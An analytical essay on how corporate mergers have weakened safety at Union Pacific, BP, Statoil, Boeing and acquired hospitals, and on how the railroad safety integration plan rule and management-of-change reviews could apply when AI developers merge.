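On the night of June 22, 1997, two Union Pacific freight trains collided head-on at Devine, Texas, on a single track without signals. One train was supposed to wait at a siding until the other arrived. The dispatcher had this condition on his screen but left it out when he read the instructions over the radio, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision and Derailment of Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* (1998). The conductor repeated the incomplete instructions, and the dispatcher approved them. Two crew members died, along with two people who may have been riding one of the trains.

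Union Pacific had four more main-line collisions by the end of August and two in October. The seven accidents killed five employees and two trespassers, and four other employees died in rail yards that year. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the government's railroad safety agency, sent as many as 80 federal and state inspectors to the company for two weeks and a second team in November. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Regulators to Monitor Safety at Union Pacific Railroad* that the FRA also placed an official at the company's headquarters, which it had never done before.

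The inspectors found dispatchers with too much work and supervisors who did not know the territory. Seven of the 43 positions at the dispatching centre accounted for 52 percent of its rule violations, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Union Pacific Railroad Safety Assurance and Compliance Program*. Officials there once took more than an hour to work out whether a speed restriction applied. The company's auditors had found one fault in 15 track authorisations, but inspectors who rechecked six of them found more than twenty.

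Train crews were exhausted. One crew worked 12 hours and then, 10 miles from its home terminal, waited another 10 hours for a van. Crew members told inspectors they could get a day off only by pretending to be ill, and 18 of the 31 engineers on one roster were on sick leave.

Training was poor too, and some supervisors recorded staff tests they had never carried out. In August, after unattended locomotives hit a freight train head-on in Fort Worth and killed two men, Union Pacific ordered staff to secure parked engines. Inspectors later found 19 improperly secured switching engines at one Houston yard. Locomotive shop workers and their managers had thought the order did not apply to them.

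### How much the merger explains

Inspectors attributed only some of this to the merger. They found that the former Union Pacific and Southern Pacific had different cultures, which they believed played a key role in how the company approached safety. They had learned from earlier mergers that safety issues "often become diluted" when a combined company concentrates on efficiency. They also linked the strain at the crew-scheduling office to the recent mergers with Southern Pacific and the Chicago and North Western.

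The audit also attributed the crew shortage to a sharp rise in retirements in the second half of 1997, growing traffic, and the six months or more needed to train a new engineer. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate railroads, blamed the dispatcher's mistake in the Devine accident on the company's lack of workload policies and the FRA's failure to set standards for dispatching. Its statement of probable cause did not name the merger. The board's *Collision between Union Pacific Freight Trains MKSNP-01 and ZSEME-29 near Delia, Kansas* (1999) raised the engineer's performance, fatigue education and crew teamwork as issues in the July collision.

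A year after the accidents, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) put more of the blame on the merger. *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, Acquisitions of Control* (1998), which the FRA issued with the Surface Transportation Board, says that Union Pacific cut 1,500 or more jobs after the merger. It had paid experienced Southern Pacific employees to leave, then sent its own staff to run trains on territory whose rules they had not learned. The two railroads' computer databases were also incompatible.

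Both accounts can be true, since a wave of retirements does more damage at a company that has just paid experienced people to leave. But the FRA was arguing for a new merger rule in 1998, so it had a reason to emphasize the merger's role. The merger probably made an overstretched railroad more dangerous, but Union Pacific might have had some of these accidents without it.

The FRA had also foreseen problems and warned the regulators who approve mergers. A statement it made during the 1997 inspections, preserved by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, mentions an earlier government filing on the merger that had identified problems with training, operating practices and the dispatch centres. But nobody had required Union Pacific to submit a plan for fixing them.

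Burlington Northern and the Santa Fe had made simpler mistakes when they merged as BNSF. The new company told staff to identify trains by the letters "BNSF" and the locomotive's number, although two locomotives, one from each old railroad, could have the same number. It also kept both railroads' operating standards, which confused crews in unfamiliar territory. These problems clearly came from the merger, and anyone who compared the two railroads' procedures on paper could have found them.

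### From Conrail to a joint rule

Regulators first required safety integration plans when two railroads, Norfolk Southern and CSX, proposed to buy a third, Conrail, and divide it between them. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) reviewed their first filings and found no systematic account of how they would carry out the division. At the FRA's request, the Surface Transportation Board, which decides whether railroads may merge, ordered both buyers in November 1997 to write detailed plans.

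The Board published the plans in its draft environmental study for public comment, and later made compliance with them a condition of the deal. The FRA agreed to monitor progress, report to the Board at least every two years, and ask it to act if the division caused safety problems.

In March 2002 the two agencies made this procedure a permanent rule. The FRA's half is Part 244 of the federal transport regulations, and the Board's half is Part 1106. The rule applies when a Class I railroad, one of the largest freight railroads, combines with another Class I railroad or combines operations with a mid-sized one. The agencies originally proposed to cover commuter lines, large new railroads and some mergers between mid-sized railroads as well.

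The Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulations on Safety Integration Plans Governing Railroad Consolidations, Mergers, and Acquisitions* (2002) defines corporate culture as the commitments, written and spoken directives, and practices that make up how managers and employees run their railroad. The 1998 proposal had included managers' "attitudes" in the definition. The new wording leaves out beliefs, which matter when no rule settles a question, but it gives inspectors something they can check.

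### What a plan must cover

For each subject, the railroads must describe how they differ and how the combined railroad will reconcile their rules. They must also list the steps required, with the staff, money and timetable for each. The table compares six of the twelve subjects with problems the FRA found in the 1990s.

| Subject | What the plan must contain | Earlier problem |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate culture | Differences in each safety-related area, the practices they lead to, and steps towards a shared set of "best practices" | Some Union Pacific managers cared more about moving trains than about safety |
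| Training | Courses and tests for staff who get a new territory or new rules | Union Pacific crews ran trains on Southern Pacific territory without the right training |
| Operating rules | The rules and timetables that will apply | BNSF kept two sets of standards |
| Dispatching | The system the railroad will use, how it will switch, and how it will set workloads | Union Pacific gave some dispatchers too much territory |
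| Staffing | Current and planned numbers for each job that will change, including safety managers | Union Pacific cut 1,500 or more jobs |
| Computer systems | How the railroads will exchange data on trains, dispatching and hazardous cargo | BNSF's incompatible databases produced inaccurate lists of what trains were carrying |

The other six subjects are locomotives and equipment, signals, track and bridges, hazardous materials, road crossings and capital investment.

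### Review and monitoring

The railroads must file their plan with the FRA within 60 days of applying to the Board to merge. The FRA checks whether the plan gives "reasonable assurance of safety at every step of the transaction" and describes a workable transition in enough detail. If it does not, the railroads must revise it until the FRA approves. The FRA sends its findings to the Board's environmental staff, and the Board makes its own decision on the merger.

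Once the Board approves a merger, the railroad must follow the plan until it has fully combined the two operations. It can propose changes, but must explain them in writing and normally wait 30 days, during which the FRA can reject them. Each day of a violation counts as a separate offence, and anyone who knowingly and willfully falsifies a required record can face criminal charges.

During this period the FRA reports to the Board on progress. FindLaw's *The Safety Integration Plan process* (2025), which reproduces part of the Board's half of the rule, says the FRA has also agreed to tell the Board when it believes the railroads have safely finished combining their operations. The reporting lasts for five years, for an oversight period that the Board chooses, or until the FRA says the work is complete, whichever is shortest. Monitoring could therefore end once a railroad had combined its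 computers and timetables, even if its employees still had two different sets of habits.

### The plan for Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern

Union Pacific is now seeking permission for a much larger merger, an $85 billion deal with Norfolk Southern. The Board rejected the first application as incomplete in January 2026 and accepted a revised one in May (Marquette, 2026, *Norfolk Southern, Union Pacific clear first hurdle in pursuit of merger*). The Board paused the case until August 18 to get more information.

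Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern's *Safety Integration Plan* (2026) proposes joining the two railroads over the three years after approval. Each railroad would keep its own approved safety programs until the combined company has reviewed both, planned their replacement and integrated them. This would avoid a period in which the old program has ended but staff have not learned the new one.

The companies expect the merger to improve safety. They argue that their lines mostly meet end to end, so their merger should cause fewer problems than one meant to eliminate duplicate routes. This argument is reasonable for track and dispatching, since most dispatchers could presumably keep the territory they know, but it is less convincing for computers and procedures. BNSF's duplicate locomotive numbers, for example, did not result from overlapping routes.

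The plan describes the companies' current state in much more detail than the transition. Its culture chapter has about fourteen pages on the two existing cultures and about two on integrating them. The plan covers the integration of dispatching, which was central to the trouble in 1997, in about one page. An appendix adds start and finish dates and estimated resources, and the companies say they are still planning, so the FRA could ask for more detail before it approves the plan.

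The public may also have less chance to comment on the FRA's findings than it did with Conrail. Under the rule, those findings would appear in a draft environmental study, but the Surface Transportation Board (2026) has waived the draft for this merger. The Board plans to publish more information earlier instead, and could still release the findings another way.

*Regulators Finally Poised to Review America's Biggest Rail Merger* (Baratta, 2026) reports that workers, shippers and rival railroads oppose the merger. In Railway Track & Structures' *UP’s Promises Not Worth the Paper They’re Written On*, the signal workers' union calls it a danger to workers and the public. The union points out that the FRA began assessing Union Pacific's safety culture in 2024 but stopped after two weeks. The union is campaigning against the deal, but a completed assessment would still have given the Board something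 to compare with the company's own account of its culture. Union Pacific (2026) announced that another union, SMART-MD, had signed a jobs-for-life agreement with the companies and that the Board had unanimously refused in September to dismiss the application.

The merger still needs approval from the Surface Transportation Board. Comments were due on November 18, 2026, and responses are due on February 16, 2027, according to the Board's *STB Adopts Procedural Schedule for Consideration of UP-NS Merger* (2026). A public hearing and final briefs will follow, so results from the safety integration plan are years away.

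### Has the rule worked?

There is little evidence on whether safety integration plans work. The only merger of two Class I railroads since 2002 was between Canadian Pacific and Kansas City Southern, in 2023. Even a good safety record after that merger could not show what would have happened without a plan.

Accident rates before and after a merger are also easy to misread. Suppose a buyer has 2 accidents per million train-miles over 60 million train-miles, and the railroad it buys has 4 per million over 20 million. Together they have 200 accidents over 80 million train-miles, or 2.5 per million. The buyer's rate appears to have risen by a quarter, although neither railroad has become more dangerous. A fair comparison would start with the two railroads' combined rate before the merger and allow for any change across the industry.

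The FRA's use of accident rates was not always convincing. In 1998 it cited the Wisconsin Central, a smaller railroad that had bought a neighbour and then sent managers to repair track and drive trains because it was short of staff. The FRA called the railroad's accident rate "static" and blamed this use of managers, but the rate had fallen by almost a quarter, from 13.79 to 10.54 per million train-miles. The managers may well have neglected their supervisory work, but these figures are weak evidence that the purchase made the railroad less safe.

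The rule does not require anyone to compare accident rates before and after a merger. The FRA approves a plan if it is thorough and workable, then checks whether the railroad carries it out. A railroad could therefore complete every step of its plan and still have more accidents after the merger.

After Devine, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the FRA had failed to set standards for dispatching or oversee it properly. This raises a doubt about the FRA's reviews, because it now judges whether merging railroads have planned their dispatching well. It learned a great deal from the 1997 audit, but the quality of its reviews depends on how well it understands dispatching.

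Even so, the rule is probably worth having. Writing a plan costs little compared with an $85 billion merger, and many of the failures of the 1990s were simple enough to catch with a written comparison. The case for the rule is weaker for culture, because a company can describe excellent practices that its field managers ignore, as Union Pacific's managers did in 1997.

### What could carry over to AI

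The plan's format would carry over best. For each subject, two AI developers could set out how they differ, what the combined company will do, and the steps, budget and dates for getting there. If one lab gives outside testers three weeks with a new model and the other gives them one week, the plan would specify which period will apply and who will pay for it. It would also state how many people test for biological and hacking risks before and after the deal. Cohere and Aleph Alpha could have included all of this when they announced their headquarters and senior posts, but they announced no plan for joint testing.

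The definition of culture would be useful too. A plan could list who at each lab delayed a launch or stopped a training run in the past two years, and what happened to them. Staff could dispute a false entry more easily than a claim that the company values safety.

Merging developers could also copy Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern's promise to keep both safety programs running until a replacement is ready. Until then, each lab's models would stay under that lab's safety framework, and the new owner could not drop either framework without a replacement. Railroads can ask the FRA to keep advanced drafts confidential. A similar option would suit AI developers because details of a test might help someone evade it.

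An AI rule would need to cover more kinds of deals, however. Part 244 counts the transfer of staff as a way of combining operations, but applies only if one railroad also merges with another or gains control of it. An exact copy of the rule might therefore not cover a deal in which one AI developer licenses another's technology and hires its staff. A rule for AI could apply whenever a developer takes over most of another's safety staff, regardless of who owns the shares.

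The inspection force would be much harder to reproduce. The FRA could send 80 people to Union Pacific because it already employed inspectors and could call on state ones, and all of them knew what a safe railroad looked like. METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring relied on one person, who visited for three weeks with the company's permission. The Board can also refuse a railroad merger, and regulators must approve the sale of a nuclear plant's owner on safety grounds, but no American agency has to approve the sale of an AI developer on those grounds.

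AI developers also lack a common measure like accidents per million train-miles. California requires reports of critical incidents, but their number could rise because more people were using the models. The worst harms may never have happened at either company, so a clean record would not show whose tests were better. Merging developers would also find it hard to choose "best practices", which the railroad rule defines as measures "tried, tested, and proven", because few AI safety tests have a long enough record to qualify.

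An AI developer's plan would need more frequent amendments than a railroad's. A three-year plan makes sense for track and locomotives, but Anthropic revised its safety framework five times in 2026. A 30-day wait for each amendment could delay an urgent improvement, so regulators could let companies strengthen a safeguard immediately and keep the waiting period for changes that weaken one. The plan would also have to cover joint work before the deal closes, since SpaceX and Cursor released a model together while Cursor was still a separate company.

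Railroads can also combine one district at a time. If new dispatching rules cause confusion in one district, the company can correct them before using them elsewhere, and most of the danger stays local. A new AI model can reach users everywhere on the day of its release, and if the developer publishes the weights, it cannot take them back. The closest a merged developer can come to the railroads' approach is probably to release its first jointly tested model to a small group of customers while still running both labs' old tests.

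## Accidents after mergers at BP, Statoil and Boeing

Union Pacific's collisions came within about a year of its merger. The gap was two and a half years at Statoil, six at BP and twenty-one at Boeing, and a longer gap allows more explanations other than the merger. The evidence that the merger contributed to accidents is strongest at BP, where investigators had the company's own memos and budgets. At Statoil the evidence is reasonably good but rests largely on interviews. The merger clearly changed Boeing, but the link to its accidents is mostly conjecture.

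### BP and the Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a unit that made ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without draining any. A gauge showed the level falling while it was rising, and a separate alarm failed. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it safely. Its vapour caught fire and exploded. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around trailers that BP had placed nearby and injured 180 people.

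The refinery belonged to the American company Amoco until Amoco merged with BP at the end of 1998. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the main federal investigation, uses internal documents to trace what happened next. In 1999 BP's chief executive told its businesses to cut their cash costs by at least 25 percent from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of refining and marketing described this as a directive more than a loose target. One refinery manager thought the cut unsafe and refused to make all of it, but Texas City cut 23 percent in a single year. Its managers saved money on inspectors, maintenance staff, fire drills and safety committee meetings. They also shrank the central training department from 28 people in 1998 to eight in 2004. They did not formally review how the cuts would affect safety.

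After the merger, BP also broke up Amoco's central group for process safety, the work of preventing fires, explosions and chemical releases. The group had written detailed standards and reported to a senior vice president. BP gave most of the group's work to individual businesses and left voluntary committees to share good practice. The Baker panel, chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, found that this left "a number of weak process safety voices" that could not influence major decisions (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007).

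In BP's defense, the refinery was in poor condition when BP acquired it. Amoco had considered replacing all its stacks of this kind in 1993 but dropped the $400 million project. In 1997 it replaced this stack with a similar one, although its own standards called for safer equipment. Maintenance spending fell throughout the 1990s, as the board's chairwoman acknowledged in Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. BP also disputed that its budget cuts had harmed safety, and its own investigation did not list them as a root cause, according to EHS Today's *CSB*.

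But Amoco's neglect made the new cuts more dangerous, and BP had six years to correct that neglect. In 2002 a study that BP's managers had ordered warned of a possible major accident. The same year, BP's engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that the explosion would have been less likely if BP had reviewed the safety effects of its changes to staff, policy and organisation, and the documents support this conclusion well.

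The evidence that two cultures clashed is weaker. The Baker panel found serious process safety problems at all five of BP's American refineries, including the one it had owned before the mergers. British investigators had criticised BP's decentralised management after a series of accidents in 2000 at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland. BP seems to have extended its own weak system to the refineries it bought, so a smoother integration might not have helped.

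### How a low injury rate misled BP

BP's managers believed that safety at Texas City was improving because they relied mainly on the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses each year per 100 full-time workers. The site reported its lowest rate ever in July 2004, and before the explosion the rate was a third of the industry average. Yet in 2004 three workers died there, and a ruptured pipe started a fire that caused $30 million in damage.

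The injury rate mostly counts common accidents such as falls and cuts. If a site with 2,000 workers has 40 injuries a year, its rate is 2 per 100. Better gloves and handrails that prevented 20 of those injuries would halve the rate. A broken gauge on a tower would not affect it until the tower overflowed. According to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, the Baker panel concluded that BP had mistaken better injury rates for acceptable process safety.

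The refinery's bonus plan encouraged the mistake. Cost measures counted for 50 percent of the plan and safety for 10 percent, and in 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure was the injury rate. BP's process safety staff at the refinery tracked overdue repairs and inspections, but those figures did not affect anyone's bonus.

Earlier problems with the equipment had given better warnings. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not look for it in the computer records. Flammable material had also escaped from the stack eight times, and the company investigated only two of those releases as safety incidents.

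AI developers could make a similar error. A merged developer might track how often its chatbot gives offensive or mildly harmful answers, because these are common enough to count and both original companies probably have the figures. That number could improve while the company fell behind on testing whether its models help people make biological weapons. It would learn more about this rarer danger by tracking how many of those tests it ran on time, how many faults reported by outside testers it had not fixed, and how often staff investigated alarms from its monitoring systems.

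### Statoil and the Gullfaks C well

Statoil, Norway's state-controlled oil company, merged with the oil and gas business of Norsk Hydro in October 2007. On May 19, 2010, a crew on its Gullfaks C platform in the North Sea lost control of the pressure in a well. Drilling fluid escaped through a hole in the steel casing, and gas flowed up to the platform. The gas did not ignite, but Statoil needed about two months to secure the well. Meland reports in *Code red*, a history published by the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, that the safety regulator found 40 breaches of the rules and thought Statoil had avoided a major accident largely by chance. Statoil was later fined 30 million kroner.

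The regulator ordered Statoil to find out why it had missed such serious faults. Statoil hired a Norwegian research institute, whose study, IRIS (2011), gives the most detailed account of the merger's effects. Its chapter on the causes draws on interviews with 52 people.

Statoil and Hydro had each brought their own system of governing documents, the internal rules and procedures for every job. Statoil's was called DocMap and Hydro's was APOS. The merged company chose APOS but kept both systems in use until 2009, then copied much of DocMap into APOS. Staff had hoped for something simpler, but specialists from the two sides fought over what to include, and managers failed to settle the argument. Interviewees said the combined system sometimes contained contradictory requirements for the same operation, so people did the job in whatever way they thought best.

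The merger also moved people away from the fields they knew. Many older employees took early retirement, and former Hydro managers took charge of fields that Statoil had run. The timing was particularly bad at Gullfaks, where the crew hit unexpectedly high pressure in the well in December 2009 and had to plug it. In January, while engineers were planning a second attempt, five operations leaders changed rigs. Two of the new drilling supervisors had never worked at Gullfaks, and neither overlapped with the person they replaced.

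For the second attempt, the team switched to managed pressure drilling, in which the crew uses a lighter fluid and controls the pressure from the surface. Interviewees said such a well normally took at least six months to plan, but the team had about three. Statoil's experts in the method offered to help, but the team made little formal use of them. Some staff had argued for drilling the well in two sections, which they considered safer. Minutes of meetings mostly recorded decisions and left out objections, so a new supervisor would not have learned from them that anyone was worried.

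The merger does not explain all of this. In 2004, three years before the merger, Statoil had a gas blowout on another platform, Snorre A, and investigators found many of the same failings, including poor risk assessment and staff who ignored procedures. Gullfaks workers had also long preferred their own ways of doing things. IRIS argues that the merger brought back problems like those at Snorre A, especially with staff rotation and governing documents. Meland concludes that the merger did not directly cause the Gullfaks blowout but made one more likely. That seems about right, although people explaining a famous accident a year later may overstate the role of a merger they disliked.

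Other research on the same merger was more favourable. Statoil, now called Equinor, spent 12 million kroner on a three-year study of the integration. Its chief executive said the researchers had found the process efficient and successful, according to Equinor's *Research on the StatoilHydro merger provides new knowledge* (2011). One of the researchers added that the organisation had been under great pressure when change was most intense, and that confidence in managers had dropped and then recovered. Another, Helene Loe Colman, found little evidence of a culture clash, according to Norsk Oljemuseum's *Merger creates StatoilHydro* (2019).

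These findings are compatible with the problems at Gullfaks. The integration went fairly smoothly onshore but much less so offshore, so a company-wide average could look good while one difficult platform had new supervisors and a confusing rulebook. A survey of all staff at a merged AI developer could miss problems in the same way, because the team that tests for dangerous abilities may be a tiny share of the workforce.

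### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, a rival aircraft maker, in August 1997. According to a common account, engineers ran Boeing before the merger, and McDonnell Douglas's managers taught it to put costs and the share price first. Harry Stonecipher, who had led McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and later its chief executive. Employees joked that McDonnell Douglas had bought Boeing with Boeing's money. In 2001 the company moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, far from its main factories. In 2018 and 2019, two 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. On both flights, software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down.

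The first half of the story, that the merger changed Boeing's culture, is well supported. Stonecipher said in 2004 that he had intended to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". Boeing's engineers also went on strike for 40 days in 2000, which suggests that their relations with management were already bad.

The link between this change and the crashes is much harder to establish. After the crashes, Congress ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture, and the panel reported to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety, and said that Boeing's safety procedures were complicated and kept changing, which confused staff. It also found that managers could still retaliate against the Boeing engineers who check aircraft on the FAA's behalf,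 although a reorganisation had reduced the risk. The panel also wanted pilots to have more say in aircraft design.

All of this is consistent with the common story, but Boeing could have developed the same faults without a merger. The panel's task was to assess Boeing at the time of its review, so its findings cannot show how much of the trouble began in 1997.

Competition is a strong rival explanation. In 2011 Boeing risked losing a huge order from American Airlines to Airbus, which was offering a more efficient version of its A320. Boeing decided to update the 737 quickly instead of designing a new aircraft, and that choice led to the MAX. Regulation is another explanation, since the FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing's own employees.

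The careers of Boeing's leaders also complicate the view that McDonnell Douglas's managers caused Boeing's problems. Phil Condit, who agreed to the merger and moved the headquarters, was a longtime Boeing engineer. Jim McNerney, who launched the MAX, came from outside both companies. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive at the time of the crashes, was an engineer who had started at Boeing as an intern. In autumn 1997, before McDonnell Douglas's managers could have had much effect, Boeing had to halt two assembly lines because it had tried to raise production too fast.

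The case would be much stronger if someone could identify a safeguard that Boeing gave up because of the merger, as BP gave up Amoco's central safety group. Until someone does, the merger is only a plausible influence on the crashes.

### How mergers weakened safety

Accident inquiries probably make mergers look more dangerous than they are, because nobody investigates a merger that isn't followed by an accident. Slides published by Offshore Norge, the Norwegian oil industry's association, report only limited evidence that drastic reorganisation raises the risk of a major accident, although reorganisations often appear among the underlying causes. The inquiries are more useful for showing how a merger can do harm than for estimating the risk. The BP and Statoil reports describe four mechanisms, each with a plausible equivalent at an AI developer.

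| Problem | What the inquiries found | Possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lost expertise | Gullfaks lost supervisors who knew the field between two attempts at the same well | The people who know why a test gives false results leave before the next model is ready |
| Unclear authority | Texas City had nine plant managers in about eight years, and its process safety team for a time reported to a department shared by several plants | Two safety heads each assume that the other can stop a launch |
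| Cost targets set before a hazard review | BP announced a 25 percent cut, then left each refinery to find the savings | The buyer promises investors savings before anyone lists which testers the company needs |
| Two rulebooks at once | Statoil combined two systems that sometimes contradicted each other; former Amoco refineries kept using specifications that nobody updated | Staff test a model under one lab's framework and report the results under the other's |

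These problems make one another worse. An experienced supervisor can work with a contradictory rulebook because she knows which rule matters, and a newcomer can manage if the rulebook is clear. Statoil gave some newcomers a confusing rulebook and a drilling method that was new to the platform. A merging company that cannot avoid all four problems could try not to have them at the same time, for example by leaving the testing staff in place until it has finished combining the rules.

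### Reviewing a reorganisation for hazards

Chemical plants already had a procedure, called management of change, for a similar problem. Before engineers replace a valve or alter a process, they write down the change, work out what could go wrong, update the instructions and train the operators. Someone with the authority to refuse then has to approve the change. American safety rules have required this procedure since 1992 for changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities.

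The rules required a plant to review the safety of a new type of pump, but not of mergers, job cuts or budget changes. It could dismiss half the people who knew how to run the pump without any review. After Texas City, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called on the workplace safety regulator to make companies assess the safety effects of mergers, reorganisations, downsizing and budget cuts. British regulators had already published guidance on such reviews in 2003. A 2002 survey found that only 44 percent of American chemical companies covered organisational change in their review programmes.

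*Guidelines for Acquisition Evaluation and Post Merger Integration*, published in 2010 by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, covers both the buyer's checks before a deal and the work of combining the companies afterwards. Checks before the deal matter because the buyer can still lower its price or set money aside for repairs. In 2002 the process safety expert Jack Philley, whom the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes, warned that a company buying an older, riskier plant takes on more risk until it improves the plant, and that the money for improvements does not always arrive. BP announced cuts at Texas City within months of acquiring it.

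California went further in 2017 and required its oil refineries to review certain organisational changes, such as cutting staff or giving workers more responsibilities, before making them. This is a sensible trigger, because a refinery may become more dangerous if it loses control-room operators, but not merely because its owner changes.

An AI developer could adopt the same practice without waiting for a law. Suppose a merged lab wants to move four of its six biological-risk testers to product work. The review would list the tasks that only those four can do and name who will take over each one. While the four are still available to help, the remaining two would run a full set of tests on an old model whose results the lab already knows. If the two miss something or take twice as long, the lab will find out before a launch depends on them. Someone other than the manager whose budget benefits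 should approve the move.

Such a review would be quicker and narrower than a railroad's safety integration plan, and the company could repeat it for every significant change in the years after a merger. It would also have suited Gullfaks, where an obvious question was whether to replace the supervisors before the crew finished a difficult well.

The practice failed at the Texas City refinery, however. The refinery's policy required a review of changes to staff and organisation, but managers usually discussed such changes informally instead. They did review a plan to give control-room operators extra duties, but failed to act properly on the findings. Investigators also found staff ticking off safety steps they had not carried out. Headquarters set the largest change, the 25 percent cut, as a financial target, and no one at the refinery treated it as something to review.

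## Hospital mergers and experiments on clashing cultures

Researchers who study hospitals can start with a list of mergers, follow every hospital on it, and compare the results with those of similar hospitals that did not merge. This method includes the mergers that went well, which accident inquiries miss because they start with a disaster and look back for causes. Hospitals suit the method because hundreds have changed owners and their records show how many patients die, are readmitted or catch an infection.

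### What a comparison group adds

Jiang, Fingar and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals*, compared 172 merged rural hospitals in the United States with 266 that stayed independent. For six common conditions, including heart attacks and pneumonia, the share of patients who died in hospital fell from 4.3 to 3.2 percent at the merged hospitals and from 4.4 to 3.8 percent at the independent ones. The fall was about 0.5 percentage points larger at the merged hospitals, which is a rough estimate of the mergers' effect.

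Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if no hospitals had merged. Researchers cannot observe that directly, but they can check whether the groups were changing at the same rate before the mergers, as Jiang and colleagues did. After adjustment for differences between patients, the estimated benefit was 0.44 points one year after a merger and 0.76 points after five.

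Accident inquiries have no comparison group. Investigators know what happened at the Texas City refinery under BP, but not what would have happened under Amoco. Studies of hospital mergers have a different weakness, because buyers may choose hospitals that were about to improve or decline anyway.

### Acquired hospitals in the United States and England

A broader American study, *Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020), was less encouraging about mergers. It followed 246 hospitals that were acquired between 2009 and 2013 and 1,986 that were not, and compared acquired hospitals with others in the same state. It excluded hospitals within five miles of an acquired one from the comparison group, because losing a competitor might have affected them too. The table shows the changes by the third year after the acquisition, which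 the researchers had chosen in advance as their main test.

| Measure | Change relative to the other hospitals | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' ratings of their experience | 0.17 standard deviations worse | 0.07 to 0.26 worse |
| Recommended steps in treatment | 0.22 standard deviations better | 0.05 to 0.38 better |
| Deaths within 30 days of admission | 0.03 percentage points lower | 0.20 lower to 0.14 higher |
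| Readmissions within 30 days of discharge | 0.10 percentage points lower | 0.53 lower to 0.34 higher |

The only clear result is the decline in patients' ratings, which is equivalent to a hospital falling from the 50th to the 41st percentile. Most of the improvement in treatment happened before the purchases, so it can't be attributed to the new owners. Deaths and readmissions did not change detectably, although the confidence interval for deaths includes an increase of up to 14 per 10,000 admissions.

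Patients' ratings kept falling for four years, which suggests that the mergers did more than distract staff for a while. The decline came largely from hospitals whose buyers already performed poorly, and Beaulieu and colleagues found no matching benefit when the buyer performed well. They treat this comparison as exploratory. If AI developers behave the same way, a lab could get worse under a careless buyer but would not necessarily improve under a careful one.

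These are averages, and Beaulieu told Harvard Medical School that some mergers may be good for patients. One possible example is NYU Langone's merger with Lutheran Medical Center in Brooklyn in January 2016. According to *Quality and Safety Outcomes of a Hospital Merger Following a Full Integration*, Lutheran had poor results and too little money for technology, and NYU Langone set out to integrate it fully. Mortality fell afterwards, but we can't tell from a single case how much of the improvement came from integration and how much from having a richer owner.

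English mergers provide a useful check because the government arranged them. *Can governments do it better?* (Gaynor, Laudicella and Propper, 2012) covers the period from 1997 to 2006, when 112 of about 223 general hospitals merged. Closing a hospital is unpopular, so politicians in closely contested seats had a strong reason to fight it. Local politics therefore partly determined which hospitals merged, which makes it less likely that the merged hospitals were already heading for better or worse results.

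Gaynor and colleagues combined the figures of the merging hospitals for the years before each merger. This avoids comparing a merged organisation with only one of its predecessors, a mistake that can make a railroad's accident rate appear to jump after a merger. Four years after the mergers, the hospitals had fewer staff, treated fewer patients, and had worse finances and longer waiting times. There was no sign of better clinical care, although the government had promised improvements for patients.

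### How much depends on the buyer

Private equity firms usually buy companies with borrowed money, which the companies then owe, and often sell them within three to seven years. *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) examined 51 hospitals that such firms had bought. Each was matched with up to eight hospitals of similar size in the same region, with the same type of ownership and teaching status, giving 259 comparison hospitals in total. The study used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, to compare about 662,000 stays at the acquired hospitals with 4.2 million at the comparison hospitals.

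They counted harms to patients in hospital that good care should usually prevent, such as falls, infections and severe bedsores. After the purchases, these harms rose by 25.4 percent relative to the other hospitals, or 4.6 more per 10,000 stays. Falls rose by 27.3 percent. Bloodstream infections from central lines (tubes into a large vein) rose by 37.7 percent, even though the hospitals inserted 16.2 percent fewer lines.

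A typical hospital in this study had perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 Medicare stays a year, so the increase is about one extra harm per hospital each year. Managers at any one hospital could easily attribute that to bad luck. Researchers can see the pattern only by combining data from dozens of hospitals, which may be why an owner can sincerely believe that its cuts did no damage.

Deaths in hospital fell slightly after these purchases, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. The hospitals were treating somewhat younger patients and transferring 12.2 percent more of them to other hospitals, so some of the sickest may have died elsewhere. A later study, *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025), also found a change in patients. It compared 66 hospitals bought by private equity with 290 others and found that the acquired hospitals' share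 of births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, fell by 12 percent. A merged AI developer could be misled in the same way if it compared harmful incidents before and after a deal without checking whether its customers had changed.

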